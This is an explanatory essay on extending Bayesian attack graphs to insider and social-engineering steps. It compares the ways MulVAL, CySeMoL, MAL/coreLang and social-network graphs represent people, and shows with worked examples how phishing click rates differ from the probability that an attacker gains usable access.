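# Modeling Insider Actions and Social Engineering Steps in Bayesian Attack Graphs

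## Bayesian attack graphs and the people they leave out

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. Each node stands for something the attacker might achieve, such as control of a server, and each arrow leads from one achievement to another that it makes possible. Intrusions usually take several steps. An attacker might take over a public web server, use it to reach an internal machine, and from there read a database that has no outside connection. A list of each machine's flaws doesn't show these routes, so a flaw that completes one may look minor. Attack graphs date from the 1990s and became popular in the early 2000s, according to Wachter's *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (2023), which surveys 70 varieties. The terminology is still inconsistent. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) reports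 that Lallie and colleagues reviewed more than 180 studies and found over 90 different definitions.

A Bayesian attack graph represents each attack step as a node that is true if the attacker has achieved a given state and false otherwise. Each node's probability depends on the steps before it, and combining these probabilities gives the probability that the attacker reaches a target. Most such graphs contain only machines and the flaws in their software. Many real attacks also include a human step, whose success depends on what a person does. For example, an employee may give a password to a caller who claims to be technical support, or an administrator may sell access. It is much harder to find a defensible probability for a human step than to add its node to the graph.

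### How the probabilities combine

Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021), in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, sort the nodes into three types. A LEAF node has no parents (no arrows lead into it) and records a fact about the network, such as that a firewall lets two machines talk. An AND node can be true only if all of its parents are true. For example, an attacker can exploit a flaw remotely only if the flaw exists and the attacker already controls a machine that can connect to it. An OR node needs only one true parent, so an attacker can compromise a server with three exploitable flaws by successfully exploiting any of them.

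Suppose an attacker wants the customer data on a company's small network, where all the probabilities are invented. On one route, the attacker captures the web server with probability 0.6 and, from there, reaches the database with probability 0.5, so the route succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. On a second, independent route, the attacker captures a backup server that holds a copy of the data, with probability 0.2. Both routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the company loses the data with probability 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

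A Bayesian network gives the same answer using a conditional probability table, which lists a node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. The fourth column is that table for the node "attacker has the data".

| Attacker controls web server | Attacker controls backup server | Probability of this combination | Probability of getting the data, given the combination | Product |
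|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| yes | no | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| no | yes | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| no | no | 0.32 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 0.44. The table seems longer than necessary, but unlike the shortcut, it still works when the routes are not independent.

Liu and Man used Bayesian networks for attack paths in 2005. In 2012 Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray gave the definition that later work uses most, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*. Their graph consists of true-or-false attributes of the network, the arrows between them, an AND or OR label for every node that has parents, and a conditional probability table for each of those nodes. For an AND node with all its parents true, the table entry is the product of the exploit probabilities. For an OR node it is $1-\prod(1-p_i)$, taken over the parents that are true (a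 noisy-OR). An exploit can fail even when every precondition is met, which Poolsappasit and colleagues name as the main difference from a classical attack graph.

Their small example has a file server that an attacker can reach through either of two flaws. The administrator puts the probability of an attack at 0.70. If an attack comes, the attacker exploits the first flaw with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.70, and then compromises the server with probability 0.65 through the first and 1.00 through the second. The network gives a probability of 0.61 that the server is compromised. Treating the overall probabilities of the two flaws (0.60 and 0.49) as independent would give 0.69, which is too high because both flaws depend on whether an attacker arrives. The attacker's arrival is a common cause, meaning a shared factor that makes several steps succeed or fail together.

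It is easy to assume by accident that attack routes are independent. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) studies a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. It multiplies the probabilities along each route and combines the routes as if they were independent, just as in the customer-data example. For one device, all 15 routes end in the same exploit, which has a probability of 0.041, yet the combined probability for the device is 0.281. If that last exploit is a single event that either works or fails, the total cannot exceed 0.041. The higher figure makes sense only if each route gives the attacker a fresh try at the exploit, which is usually doubtful for software.

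Researchers also disagree about what probability to give the attacker's starting node. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, object to a subjective 0.70 and set the node to 1, because it only records the attacker's control of their own machine. In the file-server example, that change raises the result from 0.61 to 0.87. Both numbers are correct, but 0.87 is an attempt-conditional probability, the chance of success given that someone tries, while 0.61 also includes the chance that anyone tries at all. The distinction is a matter of bookkeeping for software, but for people, especially disloyal employees, the number can't be interpreted without it.

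### What the standard model excludes

Muñoz-González and colleagues list their assumptions explicitly. They assume that exploiting a flaw on one host does not change the odds of exploiting a similar flaw on another, that probabilities stay constant over time, that all attackers have the same skills and preferences, and that the intrusion detection system may miss events but raises no false alarms. The fourth item on their list reads, "We do not consider zero-day vulnerabilities, social engineering attacks and insider attacks". (A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about.) They grant that the assumptions may look restrictive but defend them as "common in the literature".

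*Bayesian Network Models in Cyber Security* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 17 models and classed the variables in the most cited one, the 2012 model of Poolsappasit and colleagues, as technology only. Four of the 17 dealt with insiders, and two of those four had only variables about people. No model covered both insiders and outsiders, though the reviewers thought such a model would help against social engineering and against outsiders who collude with staff. Bayesian models of employees and of networks both existed, but separately. Even the phrase "malicious insider" can mislead. In the running example of the 2023 survey, Wachter uses it for an attacker who starts with an ordinary user's access to one machine. The example gives the attacker's starting position but not why a person would turn malicious.

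Newer work still mostly leaves people out. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) builds its states from software instances and takes its probabilities from software severity scores. Some work does account for people. *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on evaluating network security with AI planners, cites an older paper on using attack trees to identify malicious attacks by authorized insiders. CySeMoL, a security modelling language, has nodes for people, and MulVAL, the attack graph generator used in most of the academic literature, can represent a careless user.

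The excluded terms need definitions because official ones vary. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into an act that helps an attacker. Some definitions in NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. SNIA's *social engineering*, an entry in a storage industry dictionary, reproduces a definition from an international standard that also covers manipulating people into performing actions. The wider definition suits a graph better because an employee can let an attacker in by approving a login request, without revealing any information. A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of a user's identity or authority, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in session. One NIST definition of phishing uses this idea, describing a victim who reveals information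 that lets the attacker "masquerade" as that person.

"Insider" is the most ambiguous of these words. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, and counts harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an accidental click on a phishing link qualifies. A probability model needs a narrower sense, in which an insider is a person with legitimate access who knowingly acts against the organization. Someone whom an attacker deceives is an unwitting insider, a term that NPSA (2021), the British protective security authority, also separates from malicious insiders. The distinction matters because an unwitting insider responds to somebody else's attempt, so the probability of that response has different conditions from the probability that an insider makes an attempt.

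### Why nobody drew the people

The simplest explanation for why these graphs leave people out is that they are built from vulnerability scans. Poolsappasit and colleagues used a tool that took a vulnerability scanner's table and the network layout, then queried a database of known flaws until it found no further consequences. Matthews and colleagues describe the same method with newer tools. A scanner's findings depend on the catalogue behind it, and NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the computational logic of software and hardware components. That definition excludes human weaknesses such as fatigue. No catalogue lists which employees a convincing caller would deceive, or which would betray their employer.

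The catalogue supplies the graph's nodes and the ratings used to calculate their probabilities. Poolsappasit and colleagues compute an exploit's probability as twice the product of three ratings: where an attacker must be to reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, and how often the attacker must log in. The ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that such scores measure impact rather than the chance of success, and that researchers use them because they have nothing better. The probabilities for software flaws are therefore less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Still, every software flaw has a public score computed by a published rule, while human actions have no equivalent.

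Ben, Rahav and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework*, want to fill this gap with a catalogue of manipulation patterns, each with a severity score from 0 to 10. They work for a fraud-prevention company and have a stake in the project, but their observation that no standard equivalent exists for people fits the rest of the evidence. Their catalogue would describe ways of deceiving people in general, but it would not give the probability that a particular company's staff will be deceived, which a conditional probability table requires.

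Muñoz-González and colleagues propose modeling zero-day flaws with an extra node that has no parents and feeds into each existing security condition, and they write that the same reasoning applies to insiders and social engineering. Their method solved a realistic graph of a small company's network in under 0.05 seconds, so computing power is not an obstacle. The obstacle they name is estimating the extra node's probability, which earlier work had left to the network administrator.

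### Where a person differs from a software flaw

An attacker can try the same person many times and can also try that person's colleagues, whereas repeating an exploit against the same version of a program adds little, because it tends either to work or not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 employees each receive a deceptive message and each has a 0.03 chance of giving the attacker usable access. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.97^{50}$, or 0.78. A node for this campaign could therefore have a probability of 0.03 or 0.78, and its meaning is unclear unless the graph specifies whether it refers to one particular employee or to any of the 50.

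A person may also report the attempt. Suppose each recipient has a 0.10 chance of reporting the message, the recipients read it one after another, and the first report ends the campaign. The chance that a deception comes before any report falls from 0.78 to 0.23. With slower reports, the chance would be between these two figures. Standard graphs do not model this, since a failed exploit in them changes nothing. They also assume, as Muñoz-González and colleagues explain, that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, but an employee who realizes the mistake an hour later can have the password changed.

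IEEE's overview *Social Engineering (security)* attributes susceptibility to circumstances such as workload, clarity of roles and reporting culture, more than to a person's intelligence or education. Colleagues share those circumstances, so their failures come in clusters. Suppose the 0.03 is really an average of 0.05 in hectic weeks and 0.01 in calm ones, with each kind of week equally common. The chance of deceiving at least one of the 50 drops from 0.78 to 0.66, while the chance of deceiving two particular people rises from 0.0009 to 0.0013. A model that treats staff as independent therefore overstates the danger when one mistake by anyone is enough and understates it when the attacker must deceive two particular people.

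Finally, a person may choose to attack. The standard graph can ignore motive because it models software flaws, and it can place its single attacker outside and estimate how far that attacker gets. An insider already has legitimate access and may need no exploit at all. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about whether the person decides to attack, so the relevant quantity is the base rate of such attacks in a defined population over a defined period. Outsiders can also influence the decision. In 2025 the Medusa ransomware gang tried to recruit Joe Tidy, a BBC cyber correspondent, by offering him increasing shares of the ransom, as CIISec's *The threat you can't firewall* recounts. Modeling this would take an arrow from an outside attacker to an employee's choice, which Chockalingam and colleagues did not find in any of the 17 models they examined.

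### What the omission costs an AI developer

Leaving people out does the most harm when the software is well patched. Suppose a company patches its systems until the probability of losing a target through any software route in a year is 0.01, while the probability of losing it through a deceived or disloyal employee is 0.02. (These numbers are also invented.) If the two are independent, the total probability is about 0.03, and a graph of hosts and exploits shows only about a third of it, which is also the most that further patching can remove.

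The weights of an AI model, its trained parameters, are a target of this kind. Anyone with a copy can run the model. A company cannot cancel a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen password, so an attacker needs to succeed only once, and even a small yearly probability of theft deserves attention. Some employees need access to the weights to do their work, which gives an attacker a reason to try to get the weights through them.

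Research secrets, meaning unpublished methods, results and plans, fit the standard graph even less well. CISA's list of insiders includes people who develop an organization's products and know their secrets, and people entrusted with its future plans. These people can pass on what they know in conversation, without using a host or exploiting a flaw, so a graph of machines leaves that route out.

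## Three ways to represent a person in an attack graph

An attack graph can represent people in three ways. It can record a user's carelessness as a precondition for an exploit. It can treat the person as a component of the system, with attack steps and defenses attached. Or it can contain a separate network of people, through which an attack passes from colleague to colleague. The choice determines which probabilities the analyst must supply and how the model handles repeated attempts on the same person.

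None of these representations easily handles the case where an employee types a password into a fake login page, has second thoughts, and tells the security team half an hour later. The attacker has a working password until the team resets it.

### A careless user as a precondition

MulVAL builds its graphs by applying if-then rules to facts about a network. One of those facts is that a named user is careless, written as "inCompetent". Under one rule, a careless user will open something malicious if their computer can connect to a machine that the attacker controls. If the program that opens it has a suitable flaw, the attacker can run code on that computer with the user's privileges.

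The rules contain no probabilities. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) points out that MulVAL derives its graph by deduction, so an attack is either possible or impossible. An analyst who turns the result into a Bayesian attack graph has to add the probabilities afterwards. The carelessness fact has no parents, so it becomes a LEAF node whose probability the analyst must choose.

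Suppose the analyst sets the probability that an employee is careless to 0.10 (an invented figure), and the attacker sends that employee ten different messages. The graph still gives the attacker a 0.10 chance of success, because a careless employee falls for the first message and any other employee resists all ten. If each message were an independent chance, the probability would be $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. The single node is accurate if carelessness is a lasting trait, but not if it depends on how busy someone is that morning. Real employees are presumably somewhere in between, which one true-or-false fact per user can't represent.

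The rule also makes the user's mistake matter only when the software has a flaw. This fits a malicious attachment well, but not the employee with the fake login page, whose attacker logs in normally and needs no flaw. As Nyberg and colleagues also note, deduction leaves no room for decisions. An insider's choice to attack therefore has no natural place in the graph, and the analyst can only assume that it has already happened.

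### A person as part of the system: CySeMoL

The Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL) comes from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. An analyst draws an organization's machines, networks, accounts and staff, and the tool attaches the relevant attack steps and defenses and calculates the probabilities. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) describes 23 types of asset, with 59 attack steps and 58 defenses. The tool already contains the numbers needed for the calculation, so its users don't need to be security experts.

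A person is one of the 23 types but has no attack steps. Deception is a step on the password account, and training is a separate asset that the analyst connects to the people who receive it. An attacker gets past a login if it requires no password, or by cracking a stolen password file, guessing the password online, or deceiving someone who has it. For the last of these, the attacker must be able to reach the login, and the account must have an active user. The probability of success is then

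$$P(t) = 1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is the number of workdays the attacker can spend on the step. The rate $\lambda$ is 0.0715 per workday if the user has had security awareness training and 0.241 if not. These rates give the following probabilities.

| Workdays spent on the step | Trained user | Untrained user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
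| 20 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The values for a five-day week are so close to 30% and 70% that someone may well have derived the rates from those percentages.

Under an exponential distribution, someone who has resisted for a month is as likely to give in tomorrow as on the first day, and everyone gives in eventually. For MulVAL's careless user, by contrast, further attempts change nothing. All the figures are conditional on an attempt by a professional penetration tester using publicly available tools.

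Deception matters a great deal in CySeMoL because passwords are often hard to get any other way. If the organization enforces strong passwords and has removed the default ones, both kinds of guessing succeed with probability 0, and deception is the only way left to get past a login that requires a password. An attacker who can reach the login and has five days then gets past it with probability 0.30 if the user is trained.

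### What the CySeMoL probabilities refer to

CySeMoL applies the time limit to each attack step separately. If an attacker must deceive two untrained employees, one after the other, with five workdays for each, CySeMoL multiplies 0.70 by 0.70 and gets 0.49. At the same rates, an attacker with only five workdays in total would succeed with probability 0.34. CySeMoL therefore overestimates the chance that an attacker with little time will complete a long chain of human steps.

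The analyst also needs to decide carefully whom a person node stands for, since Holm and colleagues allow it to be either an individual or a type of individual. If an attacker has one workday per step and there are 50 trained engineers, a single "engineer" node gives a 0.07 probability of deception. Fifty separate nodes give a probability of $1-e^{-50 \times 0.0715}$, or 0.97, of deceiving at least one engineer, because the attacker gets a workday for each.

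A similar problem arises with accounts. CySeMoL applies its deception rule to each account separately, so an employee with three accounts gets three random draws. If that employee is untrained, an attacker with five days obtains at least one password with probability $1-0.3^3$, or 0.97. In practice, one phone call might yield all three passwords or none. MulVAL's single fact makes one person's mistakes perfectly correlated, while CySeMoL makes them independent given the person's training.

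CySeMoL does better with influences that people share. It samples many versions of the organization, decides at random in each version which defenses work and which steps succeed, and reports how often the attacker reaches each step. One training program can cover many employees, which makes it a common cause. Suppose the analyst gives the program an even chance of reaching its audience. With five days per step, each employee then gives up a password with probability 0.50. Two employees both do so with probability $0.5 \times 0.30^2 + 0.5 \times 0.70^2$, or 0.29, compared with 0.25 if they acted independently.

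### Where the rates come from

Holm and colleagues cite four studies for the two rates, from 2006 to 2011. Two of them, by Dodge and Ferguson and by Jagatic and colleagues, concern phishing. The other two, by Jacobs and by Stasiukonis, concern deceiving people with USB drives. Plugging in a USB drive is a different act from giving away a password, so the rates mix two events. They also predate the much larger phishing trials that organizations have since run on their own staff. The threefold difference between trained and untrained users deserves particular suspicion because it makes training look like a very effective defense.

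Some of CySeMoL's software probabilities are no better supported than the human rates. For example, a single security expert estimated the 5% chance that an attacker can extract a password file through a login function, while the human rates at least draw on observed behavior.

Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm, who published the language in 2012, found its assessments comparable to a security professional's. This is only weak evidence that the values 0.0715 and 0.241 are accurate, because an overall assessment can be reasonable even when one of its inputs is badly wrong.

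### The Meta Attack Language and coreLang

CySeMoL is difficult to adapt because its list of assets is fixed. Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström (2021) give this as the reason for its successor, the Meta Attack Language (MAL), in *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages*. MAL is a set of rules for writing attack languages. The designer of a language defines the assets, the attack steps on each, the defenses that block them, and how long each step takes. An analyst then describes a particular system in that language, and the software generates the attack graph.

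*A probabilistic attack simulation language for the IT domain* (Katsikeas, Hacks and colleagues) gives a small example with a user, a password and a host. An attacker who phishes the user obtains the password and can then authenticate on the host. Gaining access is an AND step that requires both authentication and a network connection. The time to phish the user is exponentially distributed with rate 0.1, and the time to guess the password is exponentially distributed with rate 0.02. If an attacker tries both at once, phishing succeeds before guessing with probability 5/6, whatever the unit of time.

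To use such a step in a Bayesian attack graph, the analyst chooses a period and calculates the probability that the step finishes within it. At a rate of 0.1 per day, phishing succeeds within five days with probability $1-e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.39.

MAL also allows a cap on that probability. Xiong and colleagues discuss a software exploit that, according to sources, an attacker can perform within one day with probability 0.712. They propose a 0.712 chance that the exploit is possible at all, multiplied by an exponential time with a mean of one day. This doesn't quite match the sources, because the chance of success within one day is $0.712 \times (1-e^{-1})$, or 0.45, and approaches 0.712 only over time. But the form suits people better than CySeMoL's. If 40% of employees (an invented cap) would ever fall for a certain deception, then at CySeMoL's untrained rate, an employee picked at random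 gives in within five days with probability 0.28 and within twenty with probability 0.40, and further persistence gains the attacker almost nothing.

Existing languages written in MAL make less use of this than they could. Xiong and colleagues also describe enterpriseLang, a language for company networks, in which a user has one attack step, running something malicious, and one defense, training. In the original version of the language, training always blocks the step, and an untrained user always complies. When they add probabilities to a phishing example, they assign the uncertainty to the software exploit that follows the click. The user still clicks with certainty, so including the user in the graph doesn't change the result.

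The most general MAL language for ordinary IT systems is coreLang, which Katsikeas and colleagues developed with the security company foreseeti. A modeled user can fall for phishing, which gives the attacker either the user's credentials or a hidden connection to the user's computer. Users connect to software through identities, and *Towards Automated Attack Simulations of BPMN-based Processes* (2021) explains that these identities hold the users' access rights. This improves on CySeMoL's password accounts because what the attacker gains depends on which identities the deceived person has.

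Katsikeas and colleagues demonstrate coreLang on a simplified version of a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. A user opens a malicious document, and the attacker takes over the user's computer. A text file there holds the credentials for a second workstation, which holds the credentials for a remote connection to the control network. The model represents only the opening of the document as a user action. Leaving passwords in a file is also a human failing, but the model includes it only as a fact about where data is stored, with no probability of its own. An analyst who counted the user actions in this graph would therefore miss the careless habit that the rest of the attack depends on.

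The phishing numbers in coreLang should not be treated as estimates. Katsikeas and colleagues state that the language aims to model common infrastructure, and they leave finding correct probabilities to separate work. The project has since mapped coreLang to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, according to KTH's *coreLang*. Such a mapping can reveal missing steps, but not how often a step succeeds.

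Modelers can also easily leave users out again. For their simulations, Nyberg and colleagues use a subset of coreLang with 49 attack steps and two ways to reach a computer's data, exploiting a software flaw and guessing a password. Their model of a 37-machine network includes one user account per machine but no way for an attacker to deceive anyone.

### Colleagues as a network

In CySeMoL and coreLang, an attacker deceives each person from outside. A message from a colleague's real account is more convincing than one from a stranger, so deceiving one employee can make it easier to deceive the next.

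CySeMoL has a limited version of this. It lets the analyst put people who share documents and devices into a social zone. Once the attacker controls one member's computer, the other members' computers are at risk through shared USB drives, at a rate of 0.164 per workday, which gives a probability of 0.56 over five days. Disabling the feature that automatically runs programs from a drive reduces the risk to 0. The zone models the spread of malware between colleagues but not trust, so deceiving one member makes the others no easier to deceive.

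A social graph represents each person as a node and relationships as arrows. The arrow from Alice to Bob has the probability that an attacker who controls Alice's account can use it to deceive Bob. As an invented example, suppose an outsider can deceive Alice, a receptionist, with probability 0.10 and Bob, an engineer, with probability 0.03, and a message from Alice's account deceives Bob with probability 0.30. The route through Alice succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, the same as the direct route, so the attacker deceives Bob by at least one route with probability $1-0.97^2$, or about 0.059. If the graph left Alice out, the estimate for Bob would be 0.03, about half as high.

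Trust usually runs both ways. If Bob's account can also be used to deceive Alice, the arrows form a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Writing one noisy-OR formula for Alice and another for Bob and solving them together gives Bob too high a probability, 0.064 with 0.30 in both directions. The formulas count attacks that go from Bob to Alice and back to Bob, although an attacker who already has Bob's account gains nothing by deceiving Bob again.

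One remedy is to sample by deciding at random whether each arrow would work, then checking whether any chain of working arrows leads from the attacker to Bob. CySeMoL's software follows attack steps in a similar way and keeps a list of those it has visited. Another remedy is to give each person one node per week, so that Alice's state this week depends on Bob's state last week and the arrows never run backwards in time.

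Jaafor and Birregah (2015), in *Multi-layered graph-based model for social engineering vulnerability assessment*, add the channels through which an attacker can approach someone, such as work email, personal email and social networks. They argue that models of an organization's internal systems miss the early part of an attack, when the attacker gathers information and builds a relationship outside the organization. Their case studies include an automated reverse social engineering attack, in which the attacker arranges for the victim to make contact first, a step that neither a MulVAL rule nor a CySeMoL account can represent.

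The channels matter for judging defenses. Suppose an attacker can deceive an employee through work email with probability 0.05, personal email with 0.04 and a social network with 0.03, independently. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.12. A perfect filter on work email reduces it only to about 0.07, but a graph that includes only work email would show the risk falling to zero.

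This level of detail requires probabilities that hardly anyone has. Fifty employees form 2,450 ordered pairs, so modeling three channels for each pair takes 7,350 probabilities. In practice an analyst would sort the pairs into a few types, such as close colleagues, a manager writing to a subordinate, and strangers, and estimate one probability for each type. The graph then shows how an attack could spread under those assumptions, which is useful for comparing defenses, but its absolute figures depend heavily on guesses.

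### The employee who clicks and then reports

None of the three representations handles the employee with second thoughts without some alteration.

| Representation | What the analyst supplies | How it treats a report after the click |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user as a precondition (MulVAL) | One probability per user | No place for it, except by lowering the user's probability |
| Person as part of the system (CySeMoL) | Training, accounts and the attacker's time | The attacker keeps the password |
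| Person as part of the system (MAL Simulator) | Time distributions, defenses and error rates for alerts | The report can block the next step but can't undo an earlier one |
| People as a network | A probability for each pair, and perhaps each channel | The analyst must add a rule that removes the person's outgoing arrows |

CySeMoL gives each attacker a single time setting that applies to every step. Reducing that time to reflect that the password works only until the reset would also shorten the attempt to deceive the employee.

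The MAL Simulator comes closer because its defender acts during the attack. Nyberg and colleagues have both sides move in turns, and the defender's moves take effect first. If the defender blocks logins with the stolen password in the same turn as the attacker first tries to use it, the attacker fails. Blocking them a turn later doesn't undo the attacker's login, because completed attack steps stay completed. The simulator can therefore represent the race between attacker and defender, but not the recovery of compromised machines afterwards, which real security teams do carry out.

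The simulator also allows for missed and false alerts, which suits employees, who overlook attacks and report harmless messages. Suppose 40% of deceived employees report what happened, and an analyst represents this as an alert that the defender misses with probability 0.6. If the simulator draws afresh every turn, the chance that the defender still doesn't know after five turns is only $0.6^5$, or 0.08, so the model has no equivalent of employees who never realize that they were deceived. The quality of the alerts also affects which defense is best. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiments, a simple hand-written defender was the most efficient when alerts were perfect, and a trained one had the lowest costs when they were noisy.

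An ordinary Bayesian attack graph can represent the employee's report with one extra node. Suppose the attacker takes four hours on average to use a stolen password, and the security team, if the employee reports the deception, resets the password one hour after it on average. If both times are exponential and independent, the attacker uses a reported password before the reset with probability $\frac{1/4}{1/4+1}$, or 0.2. The node "attacker uses the password" then has this conditional probability table, again with invented numbers.

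| Employee gives away the password | Employee reports the message | Probability that the attacker uses the password |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0.2 |

If 40% of deceived employees report, an attacker who has the password gets to use it with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. An analyst who only wants the final figure could leave out the extra node and multiply the probability of deception by 0.68. MulVAL's version allows only this simpler method.

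The report node is worth keeping because a report also protects other people. The security team can warn colleagues who received the same message, so the graph needs arrows from the report node to the colleagues' nodes, and a report must lower the probabilities there. The usual AND and OR nodes can't do this, since making one of their parents true never makes the child less likely. A full conditional probability table can hold any numbers, so a colleague's chance of being deceived could be 0.05 without a report and 0.01 with one. The table still averages over timing, though, and a warning doesn't help a colleague who clicked before it arrived. If timing matters, the analyst needs separate nodes for the hours before and after the warning.

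## Phishing success: what the probability refers to

In an attack graph, phishing success means that a deceptive message gives the attacker usable access. An analyst estimating the probability of a node such as "the attacker deceives Alice" can draw on simulated phishing exercises, which many organizations run on their own staff and researchers have run on tens of thousands of employees. Almost all of the resulting figures are click rates. Usable access is rarer than a click, and the difference is often large enough to change which defense looks best.

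### From a sent message to usable access

A message that asks for a password has to get past the mail filter, and the recipient has to open it, click the link and enter a real password on the fake page. The attacker then has to log in before the security team blocks the account in response to a report. The table follows one such message, with invented probabilities.

| Event | Probability, given the event before it | Probability per message sent |
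|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Opened | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Link clicked | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Credentials entered | 0.70 | 0.084 |
| Login completed | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| Not reported in time | 0.80 | 0.020 |

A phishing exercise on the same staff would produce a click rate of 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, which leaves out the filter because security teams usually exempt test messages from it. An analyst who copies 0.15 into a node called "attacker has access" overstates that node more than sevenfold. For ten people who respond independently, the chance that the attacker gets in through at least one of them would come out as 0.80 instead of 0.18. The model would also miss the effect of defenses that act after the click, such as a second login factor.

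Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, measured two of these events separately. Employees of a large company clicked on 5.67% of 117,864 simulated phishing messages and took a "dangerous action", such as submitting credentials or enabling macros (small programs inside a document), on 4.14%. About 73% of clicks therefore led to a dangerous action, but the true share is probably lower. Three of the eight messages carried attachments, and the company counted only people who enabled the macros as clickers because it couldn't see who merely opened the file. It also didn't check whether the submitted passwords were genuine.

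Even the click counts contain errors, because security software sometimes follows links automatically, which looks like a click by the employee. A hidden image usually records whether someone opened the message, but mail program settings can block it.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a click alone is often not enough for phishing to succeed, because modern systems check whether links are legitimate and prevent automatic downloads. A malicious attachment needs a different chain of steps, in which the recipient opens the file and lets it run, with no password or login involved. The two chains should be separate branches in the graph, since a defense against one may do nothing against the other.

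### Per message, per person and per campaign

The same exercise can also yield very different probabilities depending on the unit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly campaigns. The probability of a click was about 0.13 per message and 0.56 per employee over the eight months. The probability that a campaign would get at least one click was effectively 1, since even the least effective of the ten messages deceived 1.82% of its 4,931 recipients, or about 90 people.

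Converting between the click rate per message and the share of employees who click at least once requires an assumption about who clicks. If each message had independently had a 13% chance of being clicked, nearly two thirds of the employees would have clicked at least once. The actual share was lower, which suggests that clicks were concentrated among certain people. Some employees clicked repeatedly, and one clicked on every message. But hundreds of others ignored seven messages and clicked on the eighth, so a graph that permanently divides staff into careless and careful would also be wrong.

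Estimating a yearly probability also requires the number of campaigns that reach the staff in a year. An exercise can't give this number, because the organization decides how many test messages to send. All rates from exercises are probabilities conditional on an attempt.

### The chance that at least one person is deceived

An attacker who needs only one working account can write to many people. Let $p$ be the probability that a message gives the attacker usable access through one recipient, and $n$ the number of recipients. Each recipient resists with probability $1-p$. If they respond independently, all of them resist with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one is deceived is

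$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.02$ and $n=200$ (both invented), the probability that at least one employee is deceived is $1-0.98^{200}$, or about 0.98. Each employee is unlikely to be deceived, but the attacker would deceive four on average.

This calculation assumes that every campaign is equally good. In reality one message is clumsy and another arrives just as everyone expects a notice about vacation rules. All recipients of a campaign see the same message, so its quality is a common cause of their responses. To include it, let $p$ vary between campaigns according to a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. With $a=0.2$ and $b=9.8$ the mean is still 0.02. Recipients respond independently once the quality of the message is fixed, and averaging over quality gives the probability that all of them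 resist:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

The factors are 9.8/10 for the first recipient, 10.8/11 for the second, and so on up to 208.8/209. They rise towards 1 because each person who resists is evidence that the message is poor, so the next person is more likely to resist. For 200 recipients the product is 0.54, so the probability that the attacker deceives at least one person is only about 0.46.

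The average number of people deceived per campaign is four in both calculations. When all campaigns are alike, nearly every campaign deceives a few people. When quality varies this much, half of the campaigns have a $p$ below about 0.002 and one in twenty has a $p$ above 0.10. More than half deceive nobody, and the rest deceive almost nine people on average.

The amount of variation in this example is realistic, at least for clicks. Across the ten messages that Ho and colleagues tested, the click rate ran from 1.82% for a notice about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about vacation policy. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as those ten rates has $a+b$ of about 10, as in the example. Its mean of 0.13 is much higher than the example's, however, so at least one of 200 recipients would almost always click, however much the quality varied. The correction matters most for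 rare events, and usable access should be rare.

When an attacker has to deceive two particular people, the correction instead raises the chance of success, as in the earlier example of hectic and calm weeks. The chance of deceiving both with the same message rises from 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 to 0.0022.

The chance that at least one campaign succeeds in a year depends on whether $p$ is drawn independently for each campaign. Suppose the staff face ten campaigns a year, each with 200 recipients. If ten unrelated attackers write them, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.54^{10}$, or above 0.99. If a single attacker of fixed skill writes all ten, and $p$ stays the same throughout, the chance is 0.66, because a bad writer fails in all ten campaigns. Neither extreme is quite right, and the choice between them changes the yearly probability more than small changes in $p$ would.

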